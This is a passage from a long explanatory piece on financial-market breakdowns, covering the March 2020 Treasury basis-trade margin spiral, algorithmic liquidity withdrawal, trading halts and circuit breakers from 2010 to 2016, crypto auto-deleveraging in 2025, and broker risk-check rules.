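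In the same data, the yen rose sharply twice on 16 August 2007, a week after the worst of the fund losses, as computers sold dollars, mostly to people. Many observers thought funds were hurrying to close carry trades, in which investors borrow yen cheaply to buy assets that pay more elsewhere. Later that day, human traders bought dollars and partly reversed the move. The yen had jumped similarly before EBS allowed automated trading, including a rise of about 7% in one day in October 1998, so the shared positions probably mattered more than the automation.

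A two-year average is weak evidence about days like that. In the abstract of the published article, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) are careful to say that correlation did not damage the market, "at least not on average".

Herding is harmless, or even useful, when each trade reduces the reason for the next one, as when programs close a gap between exchange rates. It is dangerous when each sale gives others a reason to sell and too few buyers have the money to step in. The same fund can trade in both ways, as market-neutral funds did in 2007. They normally steadied prices by buying shares that had fallen and selling those that had risen, until their losses forced them to do the opposite.

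## Margin and forced selling: the Treasury market in March 2020

In March 2020, some hedge funds had to sell Treasuries partly because prices had become more volatile, which raised the cash they had to deposit against their positions. Mutual funds and foreign holders were already selling heavily. The market-neutral funds of August 2007, by contrast, sold because they were losing money.

### A rush out of the safest asset

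Banks, companies and foreign governments hold Treasuries as a reserve they expect to be able to sell quickly for cash. In earlier crises, investors sold shares and bought Treasuries, pushing up their prices. The pandemic began the same way, but from 9 to 18 March the ten-year yield rose by 64 basis points while share prices kept falling, according to *The Treasury market in spring 2020* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021). The note's price therefore fell by roughly 6%. A summary of her work in the BIS's *Bond markets and central banks* rules out higher expected inflation and fear of default as explanations.

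The dates below come mainly from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The U.S. Treasury Market During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021) and an April 2020 Liberty Street Economics post by Michael Fleming and Francisco Ruela. The buyer on most of these dates was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Week to 4 March | Trading averages over $1 trillion a day, a record |
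| 9 March | Yields start to rise |
| 12 and 13 March | Order-book depth in five-year and ten-year notes reaches its low |
| 13 March | The Federal Reserve buys $37 billion, bringing forward purchases it had already planned |
| 15 March | It announces at least $500 billion of purchases over the coming months |
| 16 to 18 March | It buys $40 billion, $40 billion and $45 billion; yields dip, then climb to their peak |
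| 19 March | It raises its purchases to $75 billion a day, and yields begin to fall |
| 23 March | It promises to buy as much as the market needs |
| 2 April | It begins to slow down, to $60 billion a day |

Yields peaked three days after the Federal Reserve announced $500 billion of purchases, and began to fall when it increased its daily purchases by two-thirds. Vissing-Jorgensen concludes from this and other evidence that the purchases did more to lower yields than the announcements. A promise to buy Treasuries for months doesn't give cash to an investor who needs it by tomorrow. By 10 June the Federal Reserve had bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries.

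Many kinds of investor were selling Treasuries. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service (2022) puts first-quarter sales at $287 billion for foreign investors, $266 billion for mutual funds and $196 billion for the household sector, a statistical category that includes US-based hedge funds. None of these groups had sold much in 2008. *Treasury Market Liquidity and Early Lessons from the Pandemic Shock* (Logan, 2020), a speech by a senior New York Fed official, gives a lower figure of almost $200 billion for mutual funds. Mutual funds were raising cash in case their own investors wanted to withdraw, and some foreign central banks needed dollars at home. Treasuries were the easiest assets for them to sell.

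Most of these investors sell to a dealer, who holds the bonds until it finds a buyer. Customers' trades with the main dealers rose from about $400 billion a day in February to a peak of about $650 billion. The dealers had entered March with unusually large stocks of Treasuries, and the stocks kept growing. Rising volatility made each bond riskier to hold, and many dealers told the New York Fed that their internal procedures for complying with bank regulation slowed them down. Logan reports that the spread on older Treasuries, which trade less often than the newest issues, rose to almost 30 times its normal level.

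Liquidity also worsened in the electronic order books, where dealers and principal trading firms trade the newest issues with one another. Depth in the five-year and ten-year notes fell to as little as 10% of its average since the 2008 crisis. The same amount of net buying or selling moved prices five to six times as far as usual.

### One basis trade, step by step

The hedge funds' selling came largely from a strategy called the cash-futures basis trade. Kashyap, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Treasury Market Dysfunction and the Role of the Central Bank*, trace its profit to pension funds, insurers and bond funds, which often prefer Treasury futures to the bonds themselves because a future ties up little cash and leaves them more to spend on higher-yielding corporate bonds. Their demand makes futures slightly expensive, so a hedge fund can profit by buying the bond, selling the future,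 and delivering the bond at the agreed price when the contract expires.

The profit is a few cents per $100, so the fund borrows nearly all the money. It does this in the repo market, where it sells the bond to a lender and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The lender advances a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut.

In an invented example, a fund buys $100 million of bonds and sells matching futures at prices that will earn it $100,000, or 10 cents per $100, after borrowing costs. The haircut is 1%, so the fund puts up $1 million and borrows $99 million. The clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, requires a deposit of another 1%, called initial margin. The fund keeps $500,000 in spare cash, which brings its capital to $2.5 million. It expects to earn 4% on that capital by the time the futures expire.

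Then the bond falls by 10 cents and the future rises by 20. The fund has lost 30 cents per $100, or $300,000. It would recover this at expiry, when the two prices must meet, but it has to pay now. The clearing house collects $200,000 and the repo lender about $100,000, which leaves the fund $200,000 spare. Because prices are swinging more, the clearing house also raises initial margin from 1% to 1.5%. The fund needs another $500,000 but has only the $200,000, so it must sell.

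The size of the sale follows from a simple limit. If E is the fund's capital, h the haircut and m the initial margin, both as fractions of the position, the largest position it can support is

E / (h + m).

After the loss, E is $2.2 million.

| Initial margin | Capital needed for $100 million | Largest position the fund can support | Bonds it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | $2.0 million | $110 million | None |
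| 1.5% | $2.5 million | $88 million | $12 million |
| 2% | $3.0 million | $73 million | $27 million |
| 3% | $4.0 million | $55 million | $45 million |

Neither the price divergence alone nor a rise in margin to 1.5% alone would have forced the fund to sell. The higher margin would have used up exactly the $500,000 in spare cash. A fund that tested its position against each shock separately would have passed both tests.

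To shrink the position, the fund sells bonds and buys back futures, which pushes the two prices further apart. If sales by this fund and others like it widen the gap by another 10 cents, the fund loses $88,000 on its remaining $88 million and must sell about $3.5 million more. In this margin spiral, each forced sale can trigger the next, as with the stop-loss orders in the earlier example.

The margins in the table are within the range seen in March 2020. TBAC reports that by mid-March the exchange had raised initial margin by 50% on two-year and ten-year futures and doubled it on two contracts for longer bonds. Kashyap and colleagues cite an estimate that some requirements more than tripled within days.

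A fund with offsetting positions still has to post more cash when interest rates become volatile. Kashyap and colleagues say this happens because the bond and the future are margined separately. If the fund defaults, neither the clearing house nor the repo lender can claim gains held by the other, so each sets margin as if the other half of the trade did not exist.

Payments also fall due at different times. Suppose that, before any of these losses, the bond and the future both rise by 60 cents. The fund gains $600,000 on the bond and loses $600,000 on the future. According to TBAC, it must pay the futures loss the same day but gets cash for the bond's gain a day later. The fund has only $500,000, so it would be short of cash overnight even though it had lost nothing overall.

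The damage can spread beyond the funds because dealers usually buy what the funds sell. In Kashyap and colleagues' model, dealers divide a fixed amount of balance-sheet space among holding basis positions, making markets and lending in the repo market. When dealers take on the funds' positions, they have less room for the other two activities. This raises trading costs for everyone and the cost of the borrowing that the remaining funds depend on.

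Some funds closed their basis positions before they were forced to. Brookings' *How did COVID-19 disrupt the market for U.S. Treasury debt?* describes funds that held these positions mainly to keep their borrowing lines with dealers open, and so had little reason to hold them through losses. Josh Younger, then a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, co-wrote both the Brookings piece and the Kashyap paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

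### Why programs quote smaller sizes when prices swing

The owner of a market-making program can hold its risk steady by shrinking the quotes when prices become more volatile. A common rule of thumb sets the quote size at

q = L / (σ√T),

where L is the loss the owner will accept in a typical bad move, σ is the typical price move in one minute, as a fraction of the price, and T is the number of minutes the program expects to need to resell. The square root is there because random price moves partly cancel out, so waiting four times as long only doubles the typical move.

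| Conditions | Typical move per minute | Minutes to resell | Size of quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 cents per $100 | 1 | $50 million |
| Prices swing three times as much | 6 cents | 1 | $16.7 million |
| Reselling also takes four times as long | 6 cents | 4 | $8.3 million |

The table uses invented figures, with L set at $10,000. Its last row matters because the wait depends on what other programs do. When they all cut their quotes, each one takes longer to find a buyer and has reason to cut again, even though any one of them would look well managed to its owner. Thinner order books also make prices swing more, which raises σ.

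Smaller quotes need not cause trouble if trading programs replace them quickly, and in October 2014 they did so fast enough to keep spreads narrow. Dobrev and Meldrum (2020), in *What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading*, used millisecond data to show that the programs did not replace quotes fast enough in March 2020. On 21 February, a fairly ordinary day, the spread on the ten-year note moved between two values, one tick apart. On 13 March it jumped between one tick and more than ten. Trades were using up the quotes at several price levels at once, and the order book stayed thin until new quotes arrived.

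Dobrev and Meldrum infer that dealers and principal trading firms had probably both scaled back. Logan adds that the trading firms' share of volume fell, and suggests they pulled back somewhat more than dealers. The trading firms have little capital and seldom hold positions overnight, so they could not wait several days for buyers to return. Depth in Treasury futures had already fallen by half or more several times since 2018, partly because of how these firms responded to volatility, according to a U.S. Treasury presentation.

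Other programs coped well. Dobrev and Meldrum also calculated the average spread weighted by trading volume, and it rose much less than the simple average. Some execution algorithms evidently waited for the order book to refill before they traded. The fund's program in the 2010 flash crash, which sold faster as volume rose, had no rule to make it wait.

### What the futures records show

FA Magazine's *U.S. Regulators Inch Closer To Treasuries Market Reforms* reports that a group of US regulators counted hedge funds among the largest sellers in March 2020. The Federal Reserve had been more doubtful in 2020, judging that the evidence for hedge funds as the main driver "remains weak" (quoted in Tooze 2020). Logan called their sales an important contributing factor but not the only source of trouble.

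The data are consistent with all three views. One official series shows hedge funds' Treasury holdings falling by only $35 billion in the first quarter, but Logan notes that rising bond prices raised the value of their remaining holdings, so they probably sold much more. Some funds operate in the US but are legally based abroad, and the statistics count their sales as foreign. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation concludes that nobody has the data to say who drove the selling, and urges caution about new rules. It is right about the gaps in the data, though its members include leaders of the finance industry, which would have to comply with those rules.

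*Market Liquidity in Treasury Futures Market During March 2020* (Gousgounis, Mixon and colleagues, 2025) uses much better data for one part of the market, confidential CFTC records of trades in ten-year Treasury futures from February 2012 to March 2021. The records identify the traders and show whose standing order each trade filled. The trader whose standing order is filled supplies liquidity, and the other trader uses it.

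The researchers grouped traders by name and by how they had described themselves to the regulator. They identified basis traders by their behaviour, as those whose daily position changes had a correlation of more than 15% with the profits available from the basis trade. On average, basis traders placed less than 5% of the orders that took liquidity.

Principal trading firms supplied about 40% of the liquidity in 2012 and about 72% in 2021, while the dealers' share fell from about 20% to about 10%. In March 2020 the firms' share fell and the dealers' share rose, but the firms still supplied by far the largest share.

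Gousgounis and colleagues estimated a set of linked equations on the trades of March 2020 to find out how each group affected the market. The equations predict the spread, the size of the price change and a group's trading from their values over the previous four trades. The researchers then calculated what would follow an unexpected increase in one group's activity.

| Group and activity | Effect on the spread |
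|---|---|
| Principal trading firms supplying liquidity | Narrower |
| Bank and non-bank dealers supplying liquidity | No significant effect |
| Asset managers using liquidity | Wider, the largest harmful effect |
| Hedge funds other than basis traders using liquidity | Slightly narrower |
| Basis traders using liquidity | No effect |

Principal trading firms supplied less liquidity when volatility rose, as the quoting rule would predict, and bank dealers supplied more. The researchers conclude that basis traders were not important drivers of the disruption in the futures market.

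That conclusion applies only to futures. A fund that closes a basis trade buys futures and sells bonds, so the study covers only the half of the trade where the fund was a buyer, in the part of the market that held up best. The worst strains in March were in older bonds. Gousgounis and colleagues cite Mixon and Orlov, who found that basis traders' gross exposure to bonds rose in the first quarter of 2020 as their futures positions shrank. This is some evidence against the idea that these traders sold bonds on a large scale, though a quarterly total could hide heavy sales in the middle of March.

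The spread also could not register most changes in liquidity, because it was at its minimum of one tick in 94% of the observations. As in October 2014, firms could quote much smaller quantities without changing it. The measured effects are also tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in the liquidity supplied by principal trading firms narrowed the spread by 0.005 standard deviations.

When trading and spreads change together, the method has to treat one as coming first, and some results depend on which. Gousgounis and colleagues assumed that traders see the spread and then decide what to do. With the order reversed, liquidity supplied by principal trading firms appears to widen the spread at first and narrow it only later. The researchers reject that version because, in economic theory, more supply should improve liquidity. Their choice is reasonable, but it means the conclusion that these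 firms helped depends on theory as well as data.

The equations also showed spreads narrowing after principal trading firms and bank dealers used liquidity, which should have widened them. The researchers suggest that such trading was heaviest when conditions were bad enough to bring in the Federal Reserve, whose purchases then improved the market. If so, those purchases could also have hidden harm done by basis traders. The published estimates follow each effect over only the next eight trades, so they could easily miss a margin spiral that took days.

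The study is therefore good evidence that principal trading firms remained the main suppliers of liquidity in futures, and that asset managers deserve more attention than they usually get. It does not settle what role basis traders played in the bond market.

### How far automated agents were to blame

Brookings writes that high-speed algorithmic traders "tend to evaporate" in turbulent conditions. In March 2020 they cut back, but the order books still handled very heavy volume. The sharpest deterioration occurred outside those order books.

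| Part of the market | How investors trade there | Widest spread in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Older Treasuries | Mostly with dealers, or through brokers by voice | Almost 30 times normal |
| Newest 30-year bond | Electronic order book | Over 6 times its average since the 2008 crisis |
| Newest ten-year note | Electronic order book | About twice that average |
| Ten-year futures | Electronic order book | Rose, but by less than for the ten-year note |

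The more automated parts of the market deteriorated least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs caused the breakdown. This doesn't prove that automation protected them, because firms automate trading where it is already easy, and investors were mostly selling older bonds. Dobrev and Meldrum found that currency futures deteriorated more than most Treasury futures, which also suggests that the shock was too broad to blame on one market's trading firms.

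The selling began with people who needed cash, and it overwhelmed dealers whose capacity was limited for reasons that had little to do with software. It lasted more than a week, long enough for anyone to switch off a faulty program. In all these ways it differed from the flash crash and the failure at Knight Capital. Automated agents made matters somewhat worse by supplying a thin order book that refilled slowly. Logan thinks this made it harder for dealers to shed risk and therefore to serve their customers.

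The margin rules fit the pattern of the earlier crises more closely. Raising margin when prices swing is sensible for a clearing house and does no harm while few traders are short of cash. In March 2020, the rule made traders hand over cash just when everyone else wanted it too. The rule was unsuited to those conditions and contributed to a collective failure, whether people or programs placed the resulting orders.

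Conditions in March 2020 were also rare in the data from earlier crises on which a model might have been trained. In 2008, Treasuries rose when shares fell, so a program trained on that period would have treated them as protection against losses on shares. From 9 March 2020 the two fell together. Dobrev and Meldrum list such unusual correlations among the reasons trading firms may have rationally pulled back.

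### Treasury strain since 2020

The Treasury market has had several smaller scares since March 2020. On 25 February 2021, an auction of seven-year notes drew weak demand, and prices of 20-year bonds fell sharply relative to ten-year and 30-year Treasuries. According to TBAC, the gap largely closed by the end of the next day without official help.

The tariff shock of April 2025 was more serious. *Inside the week that shook the US Treasury market* (Becker, 2025) reported moves that traders called "scary". As in 2020, prices swung widely and depth shrank. But liquidity recovered quickly once the government partly reversed the tariffs. In 2020, the Federal Reserve could not reverse the cause and had to buy the bonds that others were selling. Depth figures cannot show whether margin calls forced anyone to sell in 2025, so the two episodes may have little in common beyond a thin order book.

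During another volatile spell in September 2026, hedge funds reduced some of their bets on the difference between long-term and short-term yields (Baird-Remba, 2026, *Hedge funds sit out Treasury market volatility*). At a Brookings event that November, speakers urged policymakers to prepare for the next period of stress while markets were calm (Brookings, *Strengthening the resilience and liquidity of the US Treasury market*).

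Hedge funds still have very large positions to unwind. A Federal Reserve economist estimated that they held about $830 billion in basis trades in September 2025, or 35% of their total long positions in Treasuries (cited in Chavez-Dreyfuss and Sen, 2026, *Basis trade retreat spurs shift into new rate bets*). The trade has since stopped growing, partly because higher borrowing costs have made it less attractive.

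Some of the money has moved into swap-spread trades, which had reached $305 billion by the same date. In the version now popular, a fund buys Treasuries with borrowed money and enters a swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed interest rate and receives a variable one. It gains if the fixed rate on new swaps rises relative to Treasury yields. Unlike a basis trade, in which the two prices must meet on a set date a few months away, a swap-spread trade has no such early date, so a fund that is right about the eventual price may have to survive much longer to profit from it.

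The Dallas Fed warns that these positions carry far more risk per dollar than basis trades, and that modest withdrawals of money could force disproportionately large sales. A supervisor who tracked only the size of the basis trade would have thought the danger was leveling off while funds were moving into a riskier trade that depends on the same borrowed money.

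## Trading halts that calmed or spread a crash

Exchanges have automatic safeguards against runaway prices. The most familiar is the trading halt, a pause imposed when prices move too far or too fast. A halt rule places no orders, but it can have latent behaviour just as a trading agent can, because it acts on conditions its designers chose in advance and no person approves each use. Some halt rules are triggered so rarely that a crisis is their first real test.

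### Five seconds in the E-mini

A trading pause successfully ended the E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010. CME had designed the pause for one kind of chain reaction, in which stop orders push the price down far enough to trigger more stop orders. It took effect when stop orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than 6 index points. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes two steps in that day's chain reaction. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 took the price down to 1,058.25. This triggered another 150-contract stop order at 1,059, which took the price to 1,056.

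During the pause, CME accepted no new market orders, so new sellers had to name a price. Kirilenko and colleagues add that trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. Bids could build up for five seconds before anyone could sell to them.

The five-second pause was very short for a person, but it lasted more than 600 times as long as programs near New York normally took to respond to price changes in Chicago. During the pause, selling programs could not trade, and the fast firms could not pass contracts to one another. The joint report by SEC and CFTC staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

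The pause seems to have worked by interrupting the trading that was amplifying the original sales by the mutual fund company's program. The program itself kept selling, and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. But prices might have recovered anyway, because the E-mini was already cheap relative to SPY, which gave arbitrage traders a strong reason to buy it.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) provides better evidence on pauses. It compares 1,513 five-minute pauses in individual Nasdaq shares between June 2010 and June 2014 with similar price moves in the same shares before the pause rules existed. Pauses tended to break the price trend. Traders revised their orders soon after a pause began, which suggests that having a pause mattered more than its length. But volatility and spreads rose, and volatility stayed higher for up to half an hour afterwards.

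A short pause is less useful when real news is moving prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major announcement. On 9 April 2025, after the US government said it would suspend its tariff increases, the current version of CME's pause mechanism was triggered several times in share index futures, according to the data vendor Databento.

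### Hundreds of halts on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. The version in force by 2015, called Limit Up-Limit Down, set a band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares and the main exchange-traded funds, the band was usually 5% either way. It was 10% in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day, when prices normally swing more. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes.

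The rule had worked well when a single share got into trouble. Its first market-wide test came on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, in the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. Just 79 securities accounted for 552 of the halts.

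Most of the halts were in exchange-traded products, mainly funds. In its research note on the day, the SEC counted 1,058 halts in 327 of these products and none in the other 80%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). One fund was halted 11 times, so investors could not trade it for at least 55 minutes in total.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but that morning traders often could not carry it out. Some of the shares had been halted, and many others had not yet opened on the NYSE, where staff take part in the opening on volatile days. At 9:35, five minutes after the usual start, only 38% of NYSE-listed S&P 500 companies had opened there, according to the SEC note's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Each halt also removed a price that other traders needed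 to value their positions.

The result was uneven across three funds that track the S&P 500. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), spreads on SPY and VOO were about six times their normal width. Trading in the third fund, IVV, halted twice, and between the halts its spread was more than 250 times normal. Spreads on E-mini S&P 500 futures were only about 50% wider than usual at that time. Traders therefore had a usable price for almost the same basket of shares throughout, but too few used it to keep IVV's price in line. Options on IVV stopped trading whenever the fund did.

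Late openings were only part of the problem. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that QQQ, a fund that holds no NYSE-listed shares, had as large a discount as IVV. All the shares QQQ held had opened on time. Some market makers told the NYSE that they had wanted to buy more but had reached their own automatic risk limits. As in 2010, others feared that their trades would be cancelled, and some market-making systems had probably shut down because they classified the extreme prices as bad data.

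Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that trading in the funds stopped because volume surged while traders were supplying less liquidity. But the halt rule also slowed the recovery. More than 60% of the halts came as prices were rising, and most of those came after 9:45, when the price band narrowed from 10% to 5%.

Suppose a fund opened at $100. It could fall quickly to $90 in the first 15 minutes without a halt. If it began to recover after 9:45, a quick rise would trigger a halt at $94.50, and a second would trigger another at about $99.23. The designers had doubled the band at the open to avoid needless halts, but this made it easier for a fund to fall early than to recover later. The SEC ended the doubling at the open in 2019 (*Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, Federal Register, 2019).

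A fault also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from acting. It was meant to stop all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7%. SPY fell by 7.8% and the value of its holdings by 8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened on the NYSE. The fault may have been lucky, because SPY hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, and a halt at the bottom would have delayed that recovery.

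### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large mainland companies rose or fell by 5% during the day, trading in shares and derivatives stopped for 15 minutes. If the change reached 7%, trading stopped until the next day.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | The index falls 5% and trading stops for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after it resumes, the index reaches 7% and the market closes |
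| Thursday 7 January | Trading stops at 9:42 a.m. The market closes for the day at about 10 a.m., half an hour after it opened |
| Thursday evening | The regulator suspends the breaker |

Trading volume peaked for the day during those seven minutes on Monday, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Thursday's second burst of trading was even shorter, based on the times given in Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016).

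Economists call the usual explanation the magnet effect. As the price nears a threshold, investors who fear being locked in hurry to sell, and their sales push it there. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes this reasoning from a trader's point of view.

In a hypothetical example, an investor needs to sell within a day or so, and the market has fallen by 5%. Selling now brings in 95 yuan for shares that were worth 100 the day before. Waiting will probably bring in 96 yuan if the market stays open, or 92 the next day if it closes. Waiting is the worse choice once the chance of a closure exceeds 25%, even though the investor expects prices to recover if trading continues. Each investor who sells for this reason makes a closure more likely, which gives others the same reason to sell.

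The 15-minute halt gave everybody time to conclude that they should sell before the market reached the second threshold, which was only two percentage points away and would close trading for the rest of the day. In the E-mini in 2010, by contrast, a seller who waited risked only a five-second halt.

The evidence for the magnet effect in China is suggestive. The China Securities Regulatory Commission admitted that the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that it failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. But other researchers have found no sign that reaching 5% made the market more likely to reach 7%. Two days are too few to settle the question. Investors also had another reason to sell that week. A ban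 on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan's worth.

In Hautsch and Horvath's much larger American sample, volatility and trading volume rose before a pause, as the magnet effect predicts. But some traders also began to buy as prices fell before the pause, apparently because they knew the rule would protect them if the fall continued. A threshold can therefore attract buyers as well as sellers. Their data cover pauses in individual shares, during which investors could still trade others, whereas China's halts stopped trading in all mainland shares.

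Testing the breaker on past prices would have revealed one of its defects. BOFIT reports that the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so its thresholds were clearly too tight for a market as volatile as China's. The same test could not have shown the magnet effect, because those prices came from investors who had no threshold to worry about.

### Crypto exchanges close winning positions

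Many crypto exchanges respond to a crash by closing their customers' positions while trading continues. The main product on these exchanges is the perpetual future, a futures contract with no expiry date. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago (Chitra 2025, *Autodeleveraging*).

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as collateral and buys $10,000 of Bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would use up all the collateral, so the exchange plans to sell the position after a 9% fall, a step known as liquidation. If the price drops so fast that the exchange can sell only at 12% below the purchase price, the loss is $1,200. The trader loses the full $1,000, and somebody else must cover the other $200.

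The exchange first uses an insurance fund. When that runs out, it uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. After a price fall, these are the traders who sold futures short. The exchange ranks them by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and closes the highest-ranked positions first. Exchanges that use this ranking handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

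On 10 October 2025, liquidations exhausted insurance funds, and several exchanges began closing winning positions, a process called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes much of its data, used it more than 40 times in about ten minutes and closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. After losing traders had paid with their collateral, winning traders lost their positions and part of their profits. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from the winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

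Chitra's comparison also suggests that Binance, a larger exchange, overused the rule much more. This is harder to check because Binance does not publish enough data for outsiders to examine each decision, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains.

The rule can hurt cautious traders because the ranking ignores what they own elsewhere. A trader might own $1 million of a token and short $1 million of its futures to protect against a fall. If the price drops 30%, the trader loses $300,000 on the tokens and gains $300,000 on the futures. The exchange then closes the short position to cover other people's losses. Even if it pays the gain in full, the trader is left with $700,000 of unprotected tokens in a crashing market and would lose another $70,000 if the price fell 10% further. To remove that risk, the trader must sell tokens or futures, which adds to the selling.

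Low leverage gives some protection. At a 30% profit, a trader whose position is twice the collateral scores 60, while one whose position is ten times the collateral scores 300 and loses it first. But a hedger who put up little collateral to save cash ranks alongside the speculators. Hyperliquid's data show which positions it closed but not what their owners held on other exchanges, so it is hard to say how many of those positions were hedges.

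A hedge can also fail within a single exchange. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes isolated margin, where each position has its own collateral, from cross-margin, where a trader's positions share it. Under isolated margin, an exchange may liquidate one half of a hedge even though the profit on the other half would have covered the loss. Hedge funds in the Treasury market had a similar problem in March 2020, when the clearing house and the repo lender each ignored the half of the basis trade held with the other.

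### Scope, length and reopening

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Linked markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 2010 | One futures contract | 5 seconds | Shares and funds kept trading |
| US shares and funds, 2015 | Individual securities | At least 5 minutes each, often repeated | Futures and most funds kept trading; options on halted funds stopped |
| China, 2016 | Shares and derivatives in Shanghai and Shenzhen | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Stopped together |
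| Crypto exchanges, 2025 | Nothing; exchanges closed positions | Permanent for those positions | Each exchange acted alone |

Regulators and exchanges often recommend that linked markets stop together. Duffy did so in May 2010, partly because the NYSE had slowed trading in some shares during the crash and sent sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers. The E-mini pause worked without coordination, probably because five seconds was too short for prices to drift far apart. China's breaker was well coordinated and still failed. Coordination matters most for halts of several minutes, when traders need the missing prices to value and hedge their holdings. CME's current device stops both the future and the related options, and keeps the options paused for a few seconds after the future reopens, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*.

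The right length for a trading halt depends on why people are selling. A halt of a few seconds can interrupt a chain of stop orders, but it cannot help an investor who needs cash or has just heard bad news. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which the period of stop-loss selling keeps running while trading is halted, so the outcome depends partly on whether the halt or that period ends first.

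A halt of fixed length also ends whether or not buyers have arrived. On 24 August 2015, many securities reopened with too few buyers and stopped again within minutes. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a comment by the ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argues that the halts themselves worked and that the exchanges' differing rules for reopening were to blame. The association had reason to draw attention away from fund design, but the repeated halts support its point.

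Exchanges responded by tying the reopening of halted shares to the orders they had received. Nasdaq's proposal, in the Federal Register (2016), would apply, for example, to a share that halts after falling to $95.

1. Traders enter orders for five minutes. The share reopens if the auction can fill all the market orders at a price no lower than $90.25, which is 5% below $95.
2. If it cannot, the halt continues for another five minutes and the lowest acceptable price drops to $85.50.
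3. The limit drops by a further $4.75 every five minutes until buyers and sellers can agree on a price.

Other exchanges must also wait for the share's main exchange to reopen. Under the old rules, they could restart after ten minutes even if it had not. However, a longer halt leaves funds that own the share without a reliable price for it for longer. Wilson and colleagues accept this risk but expect clearer prices at the reopening to draw market makers back.

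### Stopping an agent and making it sell

A trading halt leaves everyone's positions unchanged. It can do harm by frightening investors into selling early or by stopping one half of a hedge, but it does not itself add sell orders to the market. A forced liquidation adds them, usually when buyers are scarcest, and the lower price may trigger the next liquidation. The margin spiral in Treasuries had the same feedback loop.

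A mistaken halt is also easier to undo than a mistaken forced sale. If a faulty price leads an exchange to pause trading in a healthy share, the owner loses a few minutes of trading. An owner whose position is liquidated instead has sold at the bottom and may have to pay more to buy back in. A kill switch that sold everything the agent held, as well as stopping it, would turn a software fault into a rush of selling.

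Stopping a trading agent can be risky for its owner, who may be left with a large position and no program to manage it. If Knight Capital had disconnected its router before trying to repair it, however, the firm would still have held its unwanted shares but would have had time to decide how to sell them.

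## What regulators required after the crises

Most rules adopted after the crises apply to individual firms. A broker must block orders that break its limits, a trading firm must test its programs before using them, and an exchange must keep its own systems running. These rules work best against internal faults such as Knight Capital's dormant code. They do much less to prevent collective failure, because firms that all hold similar positions can each pass their own checks.

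### Limits at the broker

The main US protection against a runaway trading program is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It was originally aimed at "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first.

A broker must now check orders automatically before they reach the market. The checks must block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

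The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Besides the missing limits, the SEC found that Knight had no adequate written description of its controls, and that its chief executive's 2012 certificate did not state that they complied with the rule. Anyone could have spotted that omission by comparing the certificate with the rule, without knowing anything about Knight's software. But brokers keep these certificates in their own files and the SEC sees one only if it asks, so the requirement works mainly by putting pressure on the person who signs.

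When the SEC proposed the rule, trading firms objected that the checks would slow their orders and that large customers understood their own strategies better than a broker could. The SEC compromised by letting a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the original broker must keep control of the financial limits. The objection about knowledge is fair, because a broker sees only the orders that pass through it. A fund that uses three brokers, each with a limit of $100 million, can build a position of $300 million without exceeding any of the limits.

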